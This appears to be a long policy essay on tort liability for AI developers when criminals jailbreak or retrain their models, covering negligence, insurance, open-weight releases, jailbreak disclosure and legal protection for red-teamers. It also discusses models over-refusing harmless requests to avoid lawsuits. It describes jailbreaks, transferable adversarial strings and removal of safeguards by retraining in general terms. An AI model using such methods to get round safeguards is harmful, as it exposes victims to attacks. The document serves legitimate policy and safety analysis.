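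Applying strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities could protect ordinary uses, but Ramakrishnan thinks courts would struggle to decide which capabilities qualify. An agent's ability to attack a power grid by itself presumably would, but the ability to find flaws in complicated code might or might not, and the ability to find them in simple code surely shouldn't. The only sensible way to classify these abilities is to weigh the risk each creates against the good it does, which courts already do under negligence law.

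Strict liability can also make victims less careful. Shavell assumes that a careless victim would lose some or all of her compensation, so an insurer that was hacked would still be penalized for leaving a well-known flaw unpatched. But a court might never consider why the insurer kept so many old customer records. Under negligence, the insurer would have more reason to delete them, because it would expect to bear the loss itself whenever the developer had been careful. Shavell thinks this effect on victims usually matters little because people try to avoid injury whatever the law says. He makes an exception for risks that are mainly to property, and most victims of AI-assisted crime lose money or data. His case for strict liability is therefore weaker for ordinary hacking than for blasting.

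The law professor Kyle Logue would make the liability rule depend on the type of harm. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, he proposes a federal compensation scheme modeled on workers' compensation, under which manufacturers and deployers would pay fixed benefits for all physical injuries from the use of AI systems. Victims would give up their right to sue under state law. He justifies this on three conditions: the company can reduce the risk most cheaply, consumers have little financial reason to avoid it, and the remaining harm is insurable because accidents happen independently. Losses from financial advice don't meet the last condition, since a falling market hurts many people at once. For those losses, he would rely on duties of care and loyalty, with strict liability only for failures in execution.

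A patient's death after a jailbroken agent shut down hospital equipment might fall under Logue's scheme, but it meets his conditions only partly. The hospital may have been able to prevent the attack more cheaply than the developer. The accidents also may not be independent, because one published jailbreak can lead to attacks on hundreds of hospitals in the same week.

### Developers that cannot pay

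A company can't lose more than it owns, which changes the choice among Ramakrishnan's three safety programs. If the developer has $5 billion in assets, a $200 billion catastrophe would cost it $5 billion. A 1 percent risk of that catastrophe therefore has an expected cost of $50 million to the developer and $2 billion to society. The table gives the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars.

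| Safety program | Strict liability | Negligence, if the advanced program is enough | Negligence, if only the comprehensive program is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic program, which is the worst of the three for everyone else. Negligence leads to a better outcome if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care. The developer can then avoid all liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million the basic program would really cost it.

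But if courts require the comprehensive program, the developer goes back to the basic one and accepts the risk of bankruptcy, so a stricter standard can lead to less precaution. With these figures, a company would comply with the stricter standard only if it had more than $30 billion in assets.

Strict liability would lead a company to buy the comprehensive program once its assets exceeded $37.5 billion. Above that level, strict liability is at least as effective as negligence, and more effective if courts applying negligence would require only the advanced program.

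The leading developers are now worth far more than the $30 billion threshold. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about 58 times as much, after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Victims couldn't collect all of that, since the shares would collapse after a catastrophe, but it is a reasonable measure of what the owners have to lose. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore much stronger for a small company with a powerful model than for Anthropic.

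It still applies to the largest companies if the harm is large enough. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can release a model in a way that creates a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that creates a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. The second choice adds $40 billion of expected harm. A company worth $1.75 trillion would bear only $7.5 billion of that, and one worth less than $1 trillion would bear none of it. Under negligence, a company's lawyers could at least tell its managers that a safer release might help the company avoid liability and survive.

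Developers also pay too little when victims don't know whom to sue. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* notes that taxing a risky activity has one advantage over liability, because the chance of escaping suit weakens liability's incentives. In the earlier example of attacks on hospitals and power stations, a safeguard costing the developer $4 million prevented $15 million of harm each year. If only one victim in four could trace the attack to the model, the safeguard would save the developer $3.75 million in damages, which is less than it costs. A tax would avoid this problem, but the government would have to estimate each model's risk in advance.

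### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes to address insolvency by making developers pay for catastrophes their systems could have caused. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, injuring 100 of them. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be split among the victims as punitive damages, giving each $20 million in addition to the $100,000. Weil also proposes diverting part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

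Current law would hardly ever allow this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil's award is 200 times the harm that occurred. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution.

The calculation also depends on how often near misses occur. If only one dangerous deployment in ten led to a lawsuit of this kind, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of risk, and courts would have to raise the award to $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if near misses are rare. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent large ones. He would therefore base punitive damages largely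 on how closely the two risks are connected.

Experts could sometimes test whether a jailbreak that caused one harm could also have caused a far worse one. If a gang used a jailbreak to get ransomware, experts could try the same method on questions about biological weapons. If the model answered those too, the ransomware attack would count as a near miss for a much worse event. If a separate biology filter blocked every question, the jury would have little reason to add damages for the risk of a pandemic.

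### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with the required amount rising as models become more dangerous. A company couldn't offer a model unless it found an insurer or raised enough capital to insure itself. In principle, this solves the insolvency problem. If an insurer charged Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer the full expected harm, the premium would be $2 billion with the basic program, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would then face the same total costs as society, and would buy the comprehensive program. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm has no insurance requirement, although it deals with the disasters a smaller developer couldn't pay for.

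It would be hard to find an insurer that can pay $200 billion. Kierans and colleagues describe how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this problem for nuclear power by capping the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance it could get. The cap is now roughly $16 billion, about a twelfth of the loss in Ramakrishnan's example. Kierans and colleagues add that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, which is a useful precedent for jailbreaks. Weil rejects a cap for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no set of rules could yet make the most capable models safe, so developers need to fear liability for the largest losses.

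Insurers have so far been cautious. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure lower. It also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. A month later it reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose policy has such an exclusion may itself have to pay for harm caused by its chatbot, and would have more reason to blame the developer.

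An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by an AI provider's mistake. A jailbreak that works on every copy of a model could cause that many losses at once.

Some specialists do insure AI systems. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered their performance since 2018, and the startup Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. They can set a price by testing how often a system makes mistakes. Jailbreak risk is harder to price because attackers search for the one input that makes a system fail, so an insurer can't infer much from a low average error rate. Abraham and Sharkey think lawmakers should consider whether insurance is available when deciding how much liability is reasonable. But insurers may be reluctant now partly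 because they have little claims data, and more lawsuits would supply it.

### Evidence from other industries

Injury suits against AI developers are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on safety spending. The most encouraging evidence for strict liability comes from workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990) that the rate of fatal accidents at work would be as much as a third higher without workers' compensation. Large employers' premiums depend on their own accident records, so they save money when fewer workers get hurt. An insurer could not easily set an AI developer's premiums that way, because catastrophes are too rare to leave a useful record.

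Medicine offers some evidence for Ramakrishnan's worry about over-refusal. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over their treatment but family members treated there could. They found that immunity from suits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the extra care given to patients who could sue apparently protected doctors rather than patients. A developer that refused harmless questions to avoid lawsuits would be behaving similarly.

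Liability can also drive away companies that supply a general-purpose product and earn little from its risky uses. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that new inventions in implants fell sharply as a result. Ramakrishnan gives the similar example of vaccine makers, who left the market until Congress limited their liability. An AI developer that earns a few cents from a dangerous request has the same reason to refuse it, though it can't abandon its whole market as easily as DuPont abandoned implants.

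In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that companies with low or moderate liability costs tended to spend more on research as those costs rose, while very high costs reduced research spending. Courts have barely begun to impose costs on AI developers for misuse, so a modest increase seems unlikely to stop developers from improving their models.

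Bad publicity may influence a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan cites several studies that found this, and another that found private lawsuits helped to start car recalls by uncovering defects. These findings could favor negligence, because a claimant who must prove carelessness has to investigate what the company did. The families suing OpenAI, for instance, allege that it squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. Ramakrishnan expects claimants to look for such evidence even under a more generous rule, since juries tend to award more against a company that knowingly took a risk.

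## Deployers, modifiers and open-weight models

Developers often share control of a model's safeguards with others. Many license their models to other companies, which can change the settings, retrain the model or build a service around it. Some publish the model's weights (its parameters), so anyone can do these things without asking. If a criminal then misuses the resulting model or service, a court may have to divide liability among several companies that each controlled some of the safeguards.

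### A developer, a startup and a hospital

Suppose a developer licenses its model to a startup that sells a coding assistant. The developer supplies an output filter that customers may switch off. The startup's users complain that the filter blocks ordinary work, so the startup switches it off and installs a cheap keyword filter instead. A user jailbreaks the assistant and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

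The startup knew the filter was off and could have checked who its users were, but it did not know how the developer had trained the model or which attacks had worked in testing. The developer knew both, and because it ran the model on its own servers, it could have monitored the requests and closed the startup's account. However, every user's requests came through that one account, so a few hundred dangerous ones could have gone unnoticed among millions.

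The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told NIST, the US standards agency, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, given how much control each party has. Here that seems to be the startup, which only had to leave a filter on, though the developer could have prevented the harm almost as cheaply by letting only verified customers switch the filter off. ICLE would have courts decide such questions case by case, and a jury could reasonably blame both companies.

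Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, expects such trials to go badly. In his example, a struggling company tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and they defame its competitors. The competitors could sue the company, the startup that built the agents or the developer of the underlying model. Ball thinks they would sue the developer because it has the most money. He would rather treat developers like railroads and power companies, which American law largely protects from liability for their customers' misuse. The comparison is weak for a hosted model, though, because the developer's computers process the text of every request, while a power company can't tell which customers are using its electricity to commit crimes.

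### How contracts move the cost

Developers often require business customers to agree to an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's losses if somebody else sues. OpenAI's November 2023 business terms, for example, made customers cover outsiders' claims over the applications those customers built. An indemnity affects which company ultimately bears the cost of a claim, but it doesn't stop an injured person or their family from suing the developer.

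Suppose the family's loss is $10 million and, leaving aside the criminal's share, the jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the startup and 30 percent to the developer. The startup has only $2 million.

| Rule | Developer's final cost | Family receives |
|---|---|---|
| Each company owes its own share, no indemnity | $3 million | $5 million |
| Each company owes its own share, with an indemnity | $2.4 million | $4.4 million |
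| Each company is liable for the whole loss | $8 million | $10 million |

The indemnity hurts the family because the startup now owes $3 million to the developer as well as $7 million to them. If they split the startup's $2 million in proportion to what each is owed, the developer gets $600,000 that would otherwise have gone to the family. If the startup had $50 million, the family would receive everything under any of these rules, and the indemnity would move the developer's cost to the startup. The startup would have a stronger reason to keep the good filter on, but the developer would have less reason to improve it.

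In *Statement to the U.S. Senate*, Arnold (2023), then at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, objected that a few developers with very desirable models can impose indemnities on smaller companies that can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it. Arnold recommended limiting these indemnities and letting victims collect the full loss from any responsible company. Full recovery is harsh on a developer that was only slightly careless, but the developer, unlike the victims, had a say in the matter because it could have refused to license its model to an uninsured startup.

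### Removed machine guards

Courts have dealt with a similar problem when employers remove the guards from dangerous factory machines. In 1971 a plastic molding machine injured the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old about three weeks into the job. The machine came with a safety gate, but his employer had cut a hole in the gate to mold beads onto a continuous cord. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, knew that the employer did this to its machines. According to a dissenting judge, one way to make the work safe would have added $200 to the price of a $28,000 machine.

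In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. Cooke (1980) wrote that a manufacturer does not have to make safety features that nobody can get around, no matter how foreseeable the alteration is.

The developer in the hospital case would rely on *Robinson*, but it provided a way to turn its filter off. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals repeated an exception for products that the manufacturer purposely built to work without a safety feature, and an optional filter seems to fit that exception.

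The family could also argue that the filter was badly designed. Abdus-Salaam (2014), in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, considered a machine for digging post holes whose owner had thrown away its plastic safety shield because it kept breaking. A 16-year-old girl later lost her arm. A new shield cost only $40, but the court upheld a verdict of $8.8 million that put about two-thirds of the fault on the companies that designed, made and sold the machine. The jury could find that a better shield would have survived normal use. A filter that blocks so much harmless work that customers switch it off has arguably failed in the same way. The dissenting judge thought the jury had made the richest defendants pay, which is also Ball's worry about AI.

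*Liriano* is better known for holding that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the danger of using an altered machine even when *Robinson* rules out a claim over its design. Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his hand in a supermarket's meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) recount in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* that, after that ruling, a federal appeals court upheld his claim, reasoning that even if the danger was obvious, a label could have told him that guards existed. Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran thought this defied common sense and noted that Liriano could not read English. The jury seems to have considered the warning minor, since it put 95 percent of the companies' responsibility on the employer and 5 percent on the manufacturer.

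Unlike a warning to a criminal, a warning to a deployer may be useful. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak can, within minutes, tell every customer whose filter is off. The family would still have to persuade a jury that the startup would have acted on a warning, which is doubtful if it had already ignored the developer's advice to leave the filter on.

### Models as components

The developer might also argue that it only supplied a component. The maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a dangerous finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component into that product. The trial judge applied this rule in *O'Neil v. Crane Co*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 2012. A sailor who had supervised repairs on a Navy ship in the 1960s died of a cancer caused by asbestos, and his family sued the makers of the ship's valves and pumps.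 The asbestos he breathed came from insulation and replacement parts that other companies had made.

California's highest court also ruled for the manufacturers, on a broader ground. It held that a company is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating the dangerous combination. The developer in the hospital case would probably not benefit from this rule, because its model helped carry out the attack, whereas Crane's valves released no asbestos. The rule would help a developer more if the startup had connected a well-protected model to the hospital's drug pumps through its own badly written software.

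New York, by contrast, requires a manufacturer to warn of dangers from the known and reasonably foreseeable use of its product with another company's. Abdus-Salaam (2016) held this in *In the Matter of Eighth Judicial District Asbestos Litigation*, ruling against the manufacturer Crane.

### When anyone can download the model

An open-weight release removes most of the developer's control. Ramakrishnan explains that anyone with the weights and a little technical skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies, correct a flaw in them or take them back. He reports that researchers have not yet succeeded in building safeguards that survive retraining. The developer may not know how dangerous the model is, because other people can often make it much more capable with a little extra training or software.

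A careful developer therefore has to act before release. It can test a copy of the model with the safeguards removed, give selected researchers early access to the model, or keep the weights private. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models trained without certain texts about biological threats resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject later, although they could still use such information when somebody supplied it. Filtering the training data probably works less well for hacking, because a model that understands programs well enough to fix them also understands how they fail.

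Under *Robinson*, a developer would not be liable when someone retrains its model to stop refusing, because that person resembles the employer who cut a hole in the gate. In many other states, a jury can hold a manufacturer responsible for an alteration it should have foreseen, and developers can foresee this one. Even in New York, the defense depends on the product having been safe when it left the manufacturer. A victim could argue that a powerful model was never safe to release if anyone with a decent computer could remove its protections.

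Ramakrishnan warns that extending product liability to free releases could also make people liable who had little to do with the danger. He imagines a hobbyist who downloads a defective model and offers it to the public in an application he wrote. Since product liability covers the whole chain of distribution, the hobbyist could be liable along with the developer even if he had been careful.

### Benefits and irreversible risks

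Open release has benefits. Researchers who study the inner workings of models usually need the weights, and outsiders who have them can do safety research without a developer's permission. A hospital can use an open model to search its own software for flaws without sending confidential data to another company. Open models also make customers less dependent on a few large developers. Ramakrishnan adds that American open models could increase the country's influence over global standards, although hostile governments could adapt the same models for military use.

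The main argument against open release is that mistakes are permanent. Suppose a flaw in a model's safeguards leads to $1 million of harm a week. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the flaw in three weeks, the total is $3 million. If it has published the weights, the harm could continue until criminals move on to a better model. If that takes two years, the total is $104 million.

ICLE favors a test from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, that counts only the risk open weights add beyond what closed models, other technologies and models already in circulation create. Including models already in circulation is sensible because nobody can withdraw them, but it places most of the responsibility on the first company to release a dangerous capability, which has the least experience of how people will misuse it. That company has a good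 reason to delay publishing the weights. It could first give the operators of hospitals and power grids access to the model, as Ramakrishnan describes, so that they have time to fix the flaws it finds.

### Untraceable and stolen models

Liability can give a developer a reason to publish a model's weights even when hosting the model would be safer. Using a hosted model leaves records on the developer's servers, but the victim of an attack may never be able to prove which open-weight model the attacker used. Suppose a hosted model leads to $20 million of harm a year and victims can trace 60 percent of it to the developer. Under strict liability, the developer pays $12 million. If publishing the weights doubles the harm to $40 million but victims can trace only 10 percent, the developer pays $4 million, which is $8 million less.

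Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule reduces this problem. With the same invented figures, a developer that hosts its model and protects it well owes nothing, while one that carelessly publishes the weights owes $4 million. But this difference depends on courts being willing to call the release careless. If they considered it reasonable, the developer would owe nothing either way.

Thieves can remove safeguards from stolen weights just as easily. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law already covers developers that guard their weights badly, and cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognized a duty to protect anthrax from theft and criminal use. Arnold suggests that Congress either create a duty to secure weights or make developers strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen or openly released weights. Making developers liable only when weights are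 stolen could backfire, because a developer could avoid liability by publishing the weights itself.

Arnold recognized that strict liability could discourage valuable open releases, and that even very careful companies sometimes lose data. Arnold therefore suggested letting developers apply for a safe harbor, or limiting liability to the largest developers. A size limit would protect universities and hobbyists, but it could also exempt a small company with a very capable model, and such a company would be the least able to pay for a disaster. Congress could avoid this by basing the limit on the model's capabilities instead of the company's size.

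### Developers in other countries

American rules on open release may not affect the developers that matter most, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. American companies, including Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, have built on Chinese open-weight models.

An American victim might not be able to sue a Chinese developer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a man in New Jersey had injured his hand in a British company's metal-cutting machine. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear his case because the company had not directed its business at the state. A developer that posts weights online for anyone to download could make the same argument, but the argument would be weaker if it also sold hosted access to Americans.

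Collecting the money is another problem, since Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. The lawsuits over Chinese drywall, which gave off gases that corroded the wiring in thousands of American homes, show that commercial pressure can work. One manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, ignored a judgment until 2014, when a federal judge in New Orleans barred it from doing business in the United States. In 2019, a decade after the litigation began, it agreed to pay $248 million. A ban like this would put less pressure on a developer that gives its model away, because it has fewer American sales to lose. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, which would make it easier to start a case but not to collect.

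Victims can more easily sue an American company that builds a service on a Chinese model than the model's Chinese developer. Some states already hold local sellers liable for defective products when courts can't reach the manufacturer. Texas, for instance, normally protects a seller that played no part in making a defective product, but not if the manufacturer is outside the court's jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI would encourage deployers to add their own filters or choose a developer that victims can sue. It would not help against an attacker who downloads the model and runs it himself, because no American deployer is involved. Strict rules for American developers wouldn't stop him either, and ICLE fears that such rules would lead more of the world to build on foreign models.

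## Disclosing jailbreaks and protecting those who find them

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Outsiders find many such weaknesses, and what they do next affects how soon the developer can respond, how soon criminals can copy the method, and what a court will later conclude that the developer knew.

### How software companies learned to take reports

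In the 1990s, people who found a flaw in a program often told the vendor and heard nothing back. Some began posting full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This embarrassed vendors into writing patches, but also gave criminals instructions for exploiting the flaws. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise, in which the finder keeps the flaw secret for a limited time while the vendor fixes it.

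The finder first sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and decides how urgent it is. It then writes and tests a patch while the two sides agree on a date to publish. On that date the vendor releases the patch and the finder can publish the details, so customers know why they should install it. If a flaw affects several vendors, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can coordinate their work.

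The deadline stops a vendor from stalling. CERT normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. These deadlines are customary rather than legally required, although European law has begun to impose reporting deadlines on software makers.

### Why jailbreaks fit the process badly

Publishing a software flaw helps protect customers because they have to install the patch themselves. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, so publishing a jailbreak does much less to protect anyone. It is also riskier, because anyone can paste a prompt into a chatbot, while turning a description of a software flaw into an attack often takes skill.

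Still, publishing a jailbreak lets other developers check their own models and helps the public judge whether a company's safety claims are true. Researchers can achieve much of this by describing the method in general terms and shortening or withholding the harmful output, as several did in studies described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). But a developer that would rather ignore a report faces less pressure to act on it if the researcher will never release the working prompts.

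The process also assumes that the vendor can fix the flaw by the deadline, but fixes for jailbreaks are usually incomplete. Musser and colleagues point out that a weakness may be short-lived if the developer keeps retraining its model, or may exist only in one customer's altered version. A report can therefore be out of date before anyone reads it, and a fix to the original model may not help that customer.

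Finally, one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on models from OpenAI and Google, though almost none worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. Suppose a researcher finds a method like this and tells five companies, which need between 10 and 80 days to respond. If she publishes when the fastest is ready, criminals can use the method on the other four. If she waits for the slowest, someone at any of the five companies could leak it during those 80 days. And if one of the models is open-weight, its developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, however long she waits.

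### Legal risks for testers

A tester usually breaks the developer's rules just by trying a jailbreak. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited most such research. It reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest, and that some had no way to appeal. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, showed that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted film scenes. Midjourney repeatedly banned him and kept his subscription fees.

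The risk of losing an account may deter a researcher more than the threat of a lawsuit, because she needs the account for her other work. The Copyright Office cites one team that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension. Longpre and colleagues add that nervous researchers may choose tamer subjects or share their findings only with friends.

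The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act creates a more serious risk, because it allows both prosecution and private suits for using a computer without authorization. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate had not violated it, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. A tester who types a jailbreak into her own account can make a similar argument. Her argument would be weaker if she opened a new account after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop.

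In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" by someone who tries to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to improve security or safety. It probably covers testing whether a filter can stop requests for malware, but may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not stop a company from suing. In October 2024 a senior official said the department was updating its separate guidance on disclosure programs to cover AI, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*.

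Testers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. They asked for an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice, but the Office's reasoning mostly favored the testers. The Office concluded that a safeguard against harmful answers does not control access to a work the way a password does, because almost any prompt gets through it. A jailbreak prompt doesn't disable the safeguard either, since the system processes it like any other prompt. The Office also found that section 1201 does not cover opening a new account after a ban or working around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

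The Copyright Office thought that an exemption would not have helped much, because companies' control over their own platforms is what holds researchers back. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had supported an exemption. It believed that some prompts could violate section 1201 and accepted researchers' statements that the law discouraged their work, according to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). A court could side with either agency. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the decision gives testers grounds to resist threats under section 1201 but leaves them without a clear safe harbor.

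The Librarian called the copyright process "ill-suited" to deciding such questions and urged Congress to consider them. The next review of exemptions has begun, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027.

### Promises not to sue, and bounties

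Developers could remove most of these risks themselves. Longpre and colleagues proposed that they make two promises to people who test in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, the developer would not sue testers and would treat their testing as authorized. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. These safe harbors are different from the kind that protects developers from victims' claims.

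One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal promise would depend on how a person had behaved, which a court could check afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to steal from an insurer would fail every condition. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows what the user will do. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve testers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

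How well such promises protect researchers depends on their terms. When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to anyone whose findings embarrassed them. Most existing protections also covered only traditional security flaws. OpenAI extended its protections to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper.

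In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, published a standard set of protections for AI testers (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, these are meant to cover research on AI safety and unintended behavior as well as conventional security. They help a tester only if the company whose model she tests adopts them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued for government action because Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

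Bounties give people a reason to report what they find. OpenAI runs a general bounty program for security flaws, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against biological misuse. Such prizes may need to rise as filters improve. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newest filter and found one serious vulnerability, which was not universal. Even if it had earned $25,000, that would have been about $15 per hour of testing. Some programs also require participants to keep their findings secret, so a company can use a bounty to keep flaws from the public.

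### What a report does to the developer's liability

Developers generally know that people can jailbreak their models, but a developer that receives a private report also knows about a particular method. If it does nothing and a criminal later uses that method, the victim doesn't have to argue that the company should have discovered it, because the company already knew.

A company that ignores a jailbreak report can also face punitive damages. These normally require recklessness, and ignoring a specific warning is good evidence of it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California jury learned that Ford's own crash tests had revealed weaknesses in the Pinto's fuel system before a boy was severely burned in one of the cars. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

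The case also shows that a company's tests can become evidence against it, as Ford's did. The law professor Wendy Wagner examined this problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who think a chemical made them ill must prove that it can cause their disease, and most of them will lose if the manufacturer, which is often best placed to do the research, does none.

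Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face the same temptation not to collect evidence of harm, perhaps more strongly. Regulators can demand tests or reports from makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. He doesn't think strict liability would solve the problem, because it would make evidence that a model had caused harm more damaging to the developer and so give the developer even more reason not to collect it.

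For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a weakness that criminals will use to do $10 million of damage. A thorough test costs $500,000, and fixing the weakness costs $4 million. If the developer doesn't test, victims could prove their case only 30 percent of the time. If it tests and leaves the weakness in place, its records raise that to 80 percent.

| Choice | Developer's expected cost | Expected cost to developer and victims together |
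|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $0.6 million | $2 million |
| Test, and fix any weakness | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Test, but don't fix | $2.1 million | $2.5 million |

Testing and fixing is best for everyone together, but not testing is cheapest for the developer.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that good records reduce a responsible company's exposure, and cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that documented good governance can do this. Both views can be right, because records help a company that fixed the problems it found and hurt one that didn't. But a developer that tests thoroughly will find more problems than it can fix at once, and a victim's lawyer needs a record of only the one that led to the harm.

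Ignorance may also fail as a defense. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. A developer that never tries to jailbreak its own model would likewise look careless. Not testing could still help the developer in court, because the victim would have to show what testing would have revealed, and failing to look for a danger usually seems less blameworthy than knowing about it and doing nothing.

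Outsiders can find a jailbreak in an afternoon without the developer's help, whereas they can't discover a chemical's toxicity so easily. A developer can't stay ignorant if strangers keep sending it reports. This makes protecting testers more important, because without protection, a developer that wants to stay ignorant can ban them. Even if testers are protected, a developer can avoid creating some evidence by keeping fewer records of users' conversations. Victims may need those records to prove that a model was involved.

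### Making it safer to look for problems

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example above, tripling the damages for a developer that hadn't tested would raise the cost of not testing from $600,000 to $1.8 million, making it cheaper to test and fix. Any multiple above about 2.2 would be enough. The proposal depends on courts being able to tell a serious investigation from a token one.

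Mandatory testing has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when formal compliance with the rules hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A developer could likewise pass a required test on a list of old jailbreaks without learning anything about new ones.

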